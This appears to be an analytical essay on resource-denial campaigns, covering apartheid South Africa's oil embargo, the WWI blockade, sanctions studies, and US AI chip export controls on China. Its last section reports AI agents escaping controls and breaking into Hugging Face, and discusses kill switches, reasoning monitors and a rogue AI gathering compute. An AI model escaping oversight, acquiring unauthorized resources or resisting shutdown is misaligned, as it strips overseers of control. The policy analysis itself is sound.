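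In South Africa, the loss of foreign loans had a more immediate effect than the oil embargo. By 1984 two thirds of the country's foreign commercial debt was short-term, up from 38% in 1979. As unrest spread in 1985, foreign banks stopped renewing their loans. The rand fell to $0.40, from $1.30 in early 1980, and on 1 September the government suspended repayments on $14 billion of its $24 billion foreign debt. That June, the CIA had thought it unlikely that a sudden loss of American credit would coincide with a wider loss of confidence.

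The banks left because the unrest, a state of emergency and a hardline speech by Botha frightened them, not because a UN resolution ordered them to. So internal resistance did much of its economic damage through finance. It also threatened production directly, because black workers made up nearly 70% of the workforce. The CIA concluded in 1986 that a shortage of foreign currency limited South Africa's imports more than embargoes did. The oil embargo contributed to that shortage, because South Africa paid a premium for oil and bought foreign equipment for Sasol. The embargo was probably a real but secondary reason why the government began negotiating an end to apartheid in 1990.

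### What the extra years did

South Africa had time to prepare because Iran kept selling it oil for six years after the Arab embargo began in 1973. It had only one small Sasol plant at the time. By the time Iran stopped selling after its revolution, a second, much larger plant was under construction, and a third of the same design opened in 1982. If Iran had joined the embargo at the start, South Africa would have had to find nearly all its oil elsewhere at once.

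The denying side could also have used those years to extend the embargo from crude to technology, equipment and finance, as the ANC wanted. Much of Sasol's technology came from West European contractors, and a wider embargo before 1980 would probably have delayed the large plants. Once South Africa had paid for the plants, running them made sense whenever crude cost more than $23 a barrel, even if building them had been a poor investment.

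A long embargo can also do damage that takes years to appear. The CIA expected an embargo on machinery to cause a brief boom in South Africa as the country built factories to replace its imports. Growth would then stagnate because the factories would be too small to be efficient. The CIA thought Rhodesia had followed the same course. It also estimated that a Western boycott of South African coal, steel, gold coins and farm exports would reduce growth by two or three percentage points. After ten years, an economy that grows by 0.5% a year instead of 3% is 22% smaller than it would have been, though the loss in the first year is easy to miss.

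Years of preparing for a siege also led South Africa into bad investments. In 1987 Botha approved Mossgas, a plant to make fuel from offshore gas, although oil prices had fallen and Sasol had advised that the timing was wrong. The original cost estimate was 5.5 billion rand. By mid-1990 the government had committed more than 8 billion, and people in the oil industry expected the final cost to reach 15 billion. According to the South African Reserve Bank, the plant closed in 2020, short of gas.

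Sasol did much better. The journalist Terry Bell put its profits at about 100 million rand a day in 2008, when oil was expensive. Its plant at Secunda, where Sasol 2 and 3 stand, is one of only two refineries still operating in South Africa.

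## Judging whether a campaign is working

The minister who called the Beira patrol effective was measuring the oil it kept out of one port. Blocking the supply is only the first of several things that have to go right for a campaign to work, and the later ones matter more and are harder to measure.

### From ships sunk to a change of policy

The denying side first stops some quantity of a good. The target then spends money or effort to replace it. If the target can't replace the full amount, its output falls. Lower output may weaken its forces, and its government may eventually change its policy. Harrison treats ships sunk as an intermediate product of economic warfare and damage to the enemy's fighting power as the final product.

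Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 shows how much the two can differ. The navy's chief of staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, had promised that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to sue for peace. The figures below come from Broadberry and Vonyó and from Alan Kramer's article in 1914-1918-online.

| Stage | Result in 1917 |
|---|---|
| Quantity denied | Submarines sank 630,000 tons a month from February to May; British imports fell 16% over the year |
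| Price paid by the target | Dearer food; the number of men from special labour battalions working in the ports each day rose from 2,131 in January to 5,760 in July |
| Output and consumption | Food per adult man fell from 3,418 calories a day to 3,320, still just above the estimated requirement |
| Fighting strength | In November a German general wrote that the British and French had "more munitions and guns at their disposal than ever" |
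| Policy | Britain fought on, and the United States joined it |

The navy exceeded its target for four months, and anyone who judged the campaign by tonnage sunk would have expected Britain to collapse. Even the fall in imports overstates the submarines' effect, because the British government was deliberately cutting inessential imports.

Measuring output can mislead too. German arms production rose until the summer of 1944, but a growing share of it went into air defence and never reached the front.

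Which stage counts as success depends on the campaign's purpose. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, measures the pressure of economic warfare by the change in military production, and the pressure of a coercive sanction by the loss of national income. He says the blockade of Germany in the First World War succeeded as economic warfare because it contributed to military defeat, but failed as a sanction because the German government did not give in until its military position was hopeless.

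Broadberry and Harrison think a campaign can have an effect even when weapons keep leaving the factories, because the target has adapted by using up reserves it can't use again. They think the conclusion that the campaign has done nothing is as exaggerated as the hopes that came before it.

An early verdict may also cover only a small part of a campaign. Harrison calculates that the Allies took the first 47 months of the Second World War, until the summer of 1943, to drop a tenth of the bombs they aimed at the German economy, and 60 of the war's 68 months to drop half.

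### What caused German hunger, 1914–1918

Even when the harm is obvious, the denying side may not have caused it. In December 1918 Germany's health office blamed the blockade for 763,000 civilian deaths. It estimated deaths for the second half of 1918 from those in the first half, to leave out the influenza epidemic. According to 1914-1918-online, the government counted another 150,000 influenza deaths separately. Germany was campaigning to have the blockade lifted, so it had a motive to choose a high figure.

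Later estimates are mostly lower. A German study of 1928 found 424,000 war-related civilian deaths, excluding influenza deaths and infants under one. The historian Jay Winter estimated about 300,000 excess deaths after subtracting those from influenza. Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition, but says historians have yet to establish how many the blockade caused.

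Death rates among women are useful here because they leave out soldiers. Broadberry and Vonyó compare Germany with England and Wales:

| Deaths per 1,000 women and girls | 1913 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14.3 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| England and Wales | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 14.6 |

Influenza raised both the German and English civilian death rates in 1918. The figures for 1917 are better evidence, because the epidemic had not begun and only the German rate had risen. They show that something was killing German civilians but not English ones. It could have been the loss of imported food or of food grown at home.

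To separate the two, Broadberry and Vonyó start from the pre-war diet, in which home production supplied 80% of the calories and imports 20%. By 1918 German farm output had fallen by 40% and imports by 61%. Multiplying each share by its fall gives a loss of 32 points from home production and 12.2 from imports, so the imports account for

$$\frac{20\times0.61}{20\times0.61+80\times0.40}=\frac{12.2}{44.2}\approx 27.6\%$$

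of the decline in food. They give a range of 17.5% to 27.6% for the blockade's share and blame most of the rest on mobilisation, which took men, horses and fertiliser from the farms. Harrison gets almost the same split from a table of calories, but he uses the same estimate of farm output, so his result is not an independent check.

The 61% is the fall in all German imports, and food imports may have fallen further. Germany imported about 240,000 tons of wheat and rye a month in 1913 and little more than 3,000 in 1917. But even if food imports had stopped completely, they would account for only 20/52, or 38%, of the decline under the formula. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the missing food would have been produced in Germany.

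The blockade's share of the decline is less clear, because some of Germany's old suppliers were now enemies who would not have sold to it anyway. By Kramer's figures, Russia and Canada alone had supplied a third of its imported wheat. If a third of all the lost food imports had come from enemy countries, the blockade's share would drop to about 18%. This matters more for judging the navy than for judging Allied denial as a whole, since refusing to sell also denies supplies.

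The harvest shrank partly because the blockade stopped imports of Chilean saltpetre, which made nitrogen scarce, and the army took nitrogen for shells. If, for illustration, the blockade caused a quarter of the fall in farm output, its total share would be 46%. Broadberry and Vonyó's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the harm from lost food shipments, but they go too far in treating it as the most harm the blockade could have done.

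Some of the hunger had little to do with the total food supply. Farmers hoarded crops or fed them to livestock, and the cities went short while the countryside ate fairly well. Kramer also points out that food supplies were somewhat better in 1918 than in 1917, although the blockade was almost complete by then. He thinks shortages of oil and industrial materials did more than hunger to shift the military balance. By October 1918, one German army group commander expected to lose the use of his aircraft within two months if Romanian petrol stopped arriving.

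Most Germans nevertheless blamed the blockade. They could see that ships had stopped arriving, but it was harder to see how conscripting farm workers had led to bread shortages. The Allies also kept the blockade in place for eight months after the armistice.

### Counting successes across many sanctions

The outcome of a single case can always have several explanations, so researchers have tried counting successes across many cases. In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and judged 34% of them successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the denying side got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called a product of 9 or more a success. A case therefore needed at least a 3 on both scales, where 3 meant a "somewhat successful result" on the first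 and a "modest contribution" from sanctions on the second.

Pape went through their 40 successes again and accepted five:

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Rhodesia, where he credits the guerrilla war |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | The Arab oil embargo on the United States and the Netherlands in 1973 |
| It was a commercial dispute | 6 | Compensation for property that Mexico had expropriated in 1938 |
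| The evidence can't decide | 3 | South Africa's pressure on Lesotho in the 1980s |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s |

Five successes in 115 cases is a success rate of 4%. Pape also removed 30 cases, such as wartime blockades and trade disputes, that he thought did not belong in the data, which raises the rate to five in 85, or 6%. He considered three of the five successes trivial, including one in which Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

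Elliott defended the original study in the journal *International Security*, and Pape stood by his conclusion in his reply, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat cases in which the side imposing sanctions also used force. Pape credits sanctions only if no other explanation is more credible, and he always considers military conquest more credible. The original study requires only that sanctions made a modest contribution. Pape's figure is the better guide for a government that hopes to avoid fighting, but it can't show whether sanctions help a government that is also fighting, a question Pape says he did not try to answer.

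Researchers also disagree about the facts. Harrison says the League of Nations' threats of sanctions worked against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925. Pape counts both as military coercion, because Yugoslavia was retreating from an Italian threat and the League had rejected sanctions on Greece in favour of a naval demonstration.

More data has not settled the matter. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) enlarged the set to 174 cases, and the success rate stayed at about a third. Other databases now hold many hundreds of cases, but researchers still have to reduce each long contest to a few numbers. Broadberry and Harrison prefer case studies for this reason, although eight cases are too few to give a success rate.

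In his recount, Pape also tests whether more economic damage produces more concessions. Among the eight cases where the target lost at least 4.6% of national income, he finds one success and one case he can't classify, and these two had the smallest losses of the eight. Across all 85 cases, he finds no significant relationship between damage and concessions. Iraq lost 48% of its income to sanctions in the 1990s and did not give way. With so few successes, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, but it gives planners no reason to treat a fall in GDP as a sign that the target is about to yield.

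### The threats that nobody carried out

A target that expects to give in under sanctions has good reason to give in before they start. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided to resist. Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. In 40, the target concedes. In 20, the target refuses and the government backs down. In the other 40, the government imposes sanctions, and four of them work. A database of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 10%, although threats and sanctions together succeeded in 44 of the 100 disputes.

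The older counts include some public threats, but they may miss quiet warnings that worked. They may also miss bluffs that failed, so the hidden cases are not necessarily all successes. The 44% rate is relevant to a planner deciding whether to make a threat, and the 10% rate is relevant once the target has refused.

### Does denial fail, or does it work slowly?

Pape thinks economic pressure usually fails because modern states find substitutes, as Olson had argued, their rulers shift the losses onto people without power, and nationalism makes the public willing to suffer. Broadberry and Harrison accept nearly all of this, but they think each round of substitution uses up civilian reserves until nothing is left to give up. In their view, denial can exhaust these reserves only if military force, or a credible threat of it, stops the target from escaping.

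For the first year or two, both views predict that essential output will hold up, so that figure can't decide between them. They differ on other things:

| What to watch | If substitution is winning | If the target is wearing out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing each lost unit | Steady or falling as firms learn | Rising with each round |
| Stocks | Level off or recover | Keep shrinking |
| Civilian consumption | Falls once, then settles | Falls year after year |
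| Essential output | Holds indefinitely | Holds, then drops suddenly |
| Effect of heavier fighting | Little change in what denial achieves | The same denial does more damage |

The German food figures show how the last of these could work. Germany lost imports equal to 12.2% of its peacetime food supply. Mobilisation had already reduced that supply by 32%, so the loss was 18% of what remained, and it fell on people who had given up most of their meat. Broadberry and Harrison believe Germany could have survived the blockade fairly easily if it had not also been fighting on several fronts.

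Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1945 fit the second column well, since both kept up war production for years and then lost it within months. South Africa, with its coal-to-oil plants, fits the first better. Pape's data also give some reason to doubt that coercive sanctions need many years. The eight cases he counts as successes or as indeterminate lasted 14 months on average, while those settled by force lasted 30. But stubborn targets would produce the same pattern, because sanctions on them continue until someone turns to force.

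The evidence that resource denial needs military force to succeed is weaker than it looks. Broadberry and Harrison find no long war that economic warfare could have won by itself. But in all the major wars they studied, the denying side was also fighting on land or at sea, so they have no example of a complete blockade used alone. When the target collapses, it is almost impossible to separate the effects of the blockade from those of military defeat.

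Rhodesia comes closer to a test. Pape says that ten years of sanctions did little while the government could contain the guerrillas, and that its position declined rapidly once they had bases in Mozambique. Broadberry and Harrison would expect this, but Mozambique also closed its border to Rhodesian trade in 1976. The fighting and the economic pressure increased together, so even here we can't tell how much each contributed.

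## Denying AI chips to a state: export controls on China

The Cold War is a better test of denial without fighting than Rhodesia. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments withheld weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and the two sides never went to war. Since October 2022, the United States has run a narrower campaign against China, aimed at advanced chips and the machines that make them.

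### The Cold War embargo

Western governments coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. Jamestown Foundation (2023) describes it as a gentlemen's understanding, without a treaty, among Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The embargo was a constraining one, since members wanted to weaken the Soviet bloc rather than win concessions from it.

The economists Vincent Geloso and Albrecht Ritschl found that the embargo had an observable but fairly small economic effect, and almost none on Cuba. Broadberry and Harrison, who summarise their study, add that Soviet-bloc industrial espionage also brought only small gains. Central planning did much more economic damage to these countries than the embargo did. Their effects are hard to separate, because either could leave a factory with outdated equipment.

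A breach of export controls too small to affect the Soviet economy could still matter militarily. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that CoCom had restricted. Norway's trade ministry listed them as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's registered them as older models. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the tools made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find.

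### Why chips looked like a bottleneck

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips need stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These few companies are all in the United States or in places that depend on it for their defence.

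But chips, unlike fuel, are not used up when they run. Germany's tanks stopped when their petrol ran out, whereas a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has. Export controls therefore slow the growth of China's compute but cannot halt its AI industry. Chinese companies can also move chips from less important work, such as recommending videos, to training new models. And they can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and more work to connect them.

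### Four years of changing rules

The rules of October 2022 required licences to sell China the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips, including the H800, that China could still buy. A year later the US government tightened the limits to close such loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported. The main measure has since been a chip's total processing performance:

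$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per operation}$$

The 2023 US rules set the main limit on a chip's performance score at 4,800. Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by eight gives a score of about 15,800, so the rules barred its export to China. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with a score of about 2,400, which was below the limit.

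In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of advanced chips to almost every country. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect. At the same time, the administration warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

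Dropping the rule caused confusion about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says that sales to them had needed a licence since 2023 and still did. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that in practice the subsidiaries could buy chips without one for a year, until the Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that it would enforce the requirement. Nobody knows how many chips they bought in that time, and the new guidance did not require anyone to stop using them.

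Meanwhile the United States had started to allow some sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, lets officials approve exports of chips with a score below 21,000, including the H200, case by case. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay supplies to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples. China may get no more than half as many of each chip as American customers have received.

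The United States rationed AI chips to China, as Roosevelt had planned to ration Japan's oil, but China turned most of them down. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each could have up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October and then stopped. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports.

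In November 2026 the United States tightened the rules again by restricting exports to data centres abroad that provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion.

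### China's power to retaliate

China has mostly answered with economic pressure. Planners of export controls therefore need to account for what American factories need from China. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended those controls. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The US suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

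The best chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, but an invasion would be more likely to deprive everyone of their chips than to give them to China. Japan went to war in 1941 partly to seize oilfields, which can produce for whoever holds them once the wells are repaired. TSMC's factories, by contrast, need a constant supply of foreign parts, materials and expertise.

### Stockpiles and home-made chips

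Chinese companies bought what they could before each new restriction took effect. ASML's annual reports show that its total sales in China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to €10 billion in 2024, although it has never been allowed to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. The machines it could sell are a more useful stockpile than finished chips, because a factory can use them to make chips for years. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had also obtained more than two million AI processors that TSMC had made nominally for other customers.

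Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips, meaning the share that work, had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. At the higher yield, a factory could make almost twice as many working chips with the same machines. Export controls can prevent this kind of improvement only by cutting off spare parts and servicing.

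Output was still low in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a third of the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler had a reason to stress that the controls were working, and his figure may leave out chips assembled from the TSMC stockpile. Production has grown since then, and by August 2026 James thought Chinese-made chips had already won the domestic market. Huawei doesn't publish its yields or output, so outsiders must estimate both.

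### Smuggled and rented chips

The trade through Malaysia and Indonesia looks much like the lard trade through Copenhagen in 1914. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips.

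Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. That gap alone proves little, because Taiwan records a shipment's first destination and China records where the goods were made, so even an ordinary server shipped through Malaysia would add to it. The prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, and only servers full of AI chips cost that much.

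Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, or about a fifth of their total. The rest must have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. They think re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but they keep most of their evidence for this private. A million chips is therefore plausible, but the public figures support only part of that number.

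A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can also rent time on one in another country. The November rule is meant to close this gap, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was one large buyer in the region. American investigators have been looking into it since 2024, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

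Renting is harder to detect than smuggling, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. The denying side has to find out who is using them, so the new rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The threat has already frightened intermediary firms. The site reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled. Nanos and colleagues say that banks have paused loans and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

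Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the bill has not become law. If renting abroad becomes difficult, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. They would then be using their own chips for the most sensitive work first, much as Olson would have predicted.

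### Models that need less compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 how far a developer could stretch a limited supply of chips. It trained its V3 model on H800s, the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each word or part of a word, which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth of what using them all would require. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million.

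That figure is still good evidence that clever engineering can replace some chips, though it excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek said. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American developers can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency reduces the compute China needs for a model of a given quality, but it does much less to close the gap with a rival who can use the same methods.

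### Learning from American models

Only a developer who is behind gains much from distillation. A strong "teacher" model answers questions or works through problems, and the developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. OpenAI had paid for the compute to train o1, and the Chinese team could reuse the model's answers.

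In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the six companies took billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from the models in millions of exchanges. It calls distillation the core of their strategy and says DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of this data.

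The advisory is less precise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and a later model, R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the original V3 and R1 had both come out by January of that year, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only to train later versions.

The amount of distilled text is also small. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese developers and its Claude models, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, it would be about 1%. Distillation can teach a model to reason or write code once the model has been trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, but developers still need chips for that earlier training, and more chips to serve their users.

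One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data mattered as much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities acquired through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The coming year should help to settle the disagreement. If American companies block most distillation and Chinese models then fall further behind, that would support the official's view.

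### The case that the controls work

Supporters of the controls can accept all of this and still point out that China has far less compute than America, even if its models may be nearly as good. Introl says the gap in compute has widened under the controls. OpenAI reported having about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025, more than the estimated total for all the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. China also has domestically made chips, rented chips and chips it bought legally. But Chinese companies' willingness to smuggle chips and rent them abroad suggests that they don't have enough.

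A gap in compute translates into a delay. If the leader has $G$ times as much compute as the follower, and both multiply theirs by $g$ every year, the follower is

$$L=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

years behind. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China. If compute triples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, China is about a year and a half behind. If it grows by only half each year, China is four years behind. The same formula gives the value of closing a leak. If smuggling adds a quarter to China's compute, the ratio falls from five to four, which saves China two and a half months in the first case and six and a half in the second.

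So even a successful campaign causes only a limited delay, which is shorter when the technology is growing fastest. Whether the campaign is worthwhile depends on what happens during the delay. A lead of eighteen months could be decisive if AI soon starts to speed up AI research, but would matter much less if AI's effects take decades to spread through the economy.

### The case that they backfire

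Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls have given Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a market, which subsidies never could. Before 2022 a Chinese developer had little reason to struggle with an inferior chip and unfamiliar software when it could buy Nvidia's. Now it has to, and each customer helps the chipmaker find faults and pay for the next design. On this view, America is giving up revenue and creating a future competitor. South Africa's coal-to-oil plants are a precedent, since they kept running long after the embargo that had justified them ended.

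One weakness of the argument is that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national goal the next year. In 2026 it chose to protect that industry by holding back H200s that its companies wanted and the United States was willing to sell. The controls may have made China more determined to do this by showing how quickly Washington could cut off the supply. If so, lifting them now would not undo the damage. But selling freely since 2022 would not have guaranteed Nvidia the Chinese market either.

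Both sides can be right for a while, because a protected industry can grow quickly and still leave the country short of chips. Huawei's sales outside China would be better evidence. If it begins to win customers in countries where Nvidia can sell freely, the controls have helped create a real competitor, but if it sells only at home, to buyers with no alternative, it is closer to Sasol. The source of the chips also matters, because output that depends on TSMC's processors, imported memory and ASML machines bought before 2025 will suffer as supplies run short and the machines wear out, while output from Chinese machines will not.

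The controls have probably slowed the growth of China's compute so far, and would probably have slowed it more if the United States had changed its policy less often. The evidence that they have kept Chinese models far behind is weak. It is too early to say whether they have made China's chip industry stronger than it would have been without them, because a new generation of factories takes years to build and the controls are only four years old.

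## Denying compute to an AI system that resists

Export controls slow the growth of a country's compute over several years. Some AI safety researchers study a harder task: taking away compute that an AI system is already using. In their scenario, the system, usually called a rogue AI, acts against its developers' wishes and resists attempts to stop it. Governments and companies then try to cut off its chips, electricity or network access.

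The closest real case came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes this as "unauthorized resource acquisition". The incident was far smaller than the emergencies researchers have in mind, so most of the literature consists of scenarios and untested plans.

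### Acting before it spreads

While a rogue AI runs only in its developer's data centre, the developer can switch off the servers, but noticing the problem in time is difficult. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its procedures so that an AI monitor reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's monitoring was less reliable in tests. Of 40 simulated attacks, it caught eight in all ten trials and 20 in none.

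*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after an escape when even a capable system still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet arranged backups. After that, the denying side has to escalate through increasingly damaging measures. First, a developer isolates the system or closes a single data centre. Next, governments shut down groups of data centres and parts of the network. At the most extreme stage, they cut off electricity and industrial production over wide areas, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

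Preparation could make the lower steps faster. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Lieu's website. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. This could stop even chips that nobody can locate, but it would not affect the millions already in use that run without a licence.

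### When it has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, examines what the United States could do alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

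Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though a capable AI might find other routes. A shutdown would also deprive people of the network they need to organise the search for the AI.

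Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power to keep it from the rogue AI. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, because a tool with enough autonomy to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. The defenders would have one advantage, which is that they could run their tools on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather processing power from many separate machines.

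The study's pessimistic conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but would prefer them where the authorities know which data centre to cut off.

### How much compute it could gain

Published figures for a rogue AI's compute are guesses. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, describes about 100,000 copies of various rogue AIs running by November 2026 and a million by April 2027. Nobody has reported anything close to 100,000 copies, so at least the dates were too early.

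The share of the world's compute that a million copies would use depends on the size of the model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. A million copies would use 1% of that if each needed one H100, and 8% if each needed eight. SemiAnalysis estimates that about a million restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, where the buyers were companies with money, warehouses and a government that did not object. A fugitive AI would probably struggle to get more by renting and stealing.

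A rogue AI would not have to take compute from the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that others hold much of the world's supply. Public information would not be enough to find all of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on over 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that this was only 10–20% of the total. The largest are easier to spot, because they contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A rogue AI could therefore run copies of itself in secret far more easily than it could train a much larger successor.

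### Putting the historical steps to the case

The entries for an AI in this table are conjecture, while those for the states summarise what they did.

| Target and input | Stock to draw on | Uses to give up | Substitutes | Outside help | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914–18: nitrates and food | Stored and captured saltpetre | Fertiliser | Nitrogen from air and coal | Neutral neighbours | Submarine warfare |
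| Germany, 1939–45: oil | About six months of fuel from May 1944 | Few left by 1944 | Petrol from coal | Romania, until August 1944 | Invaded the Soviet Union, partly from fear of blockade |
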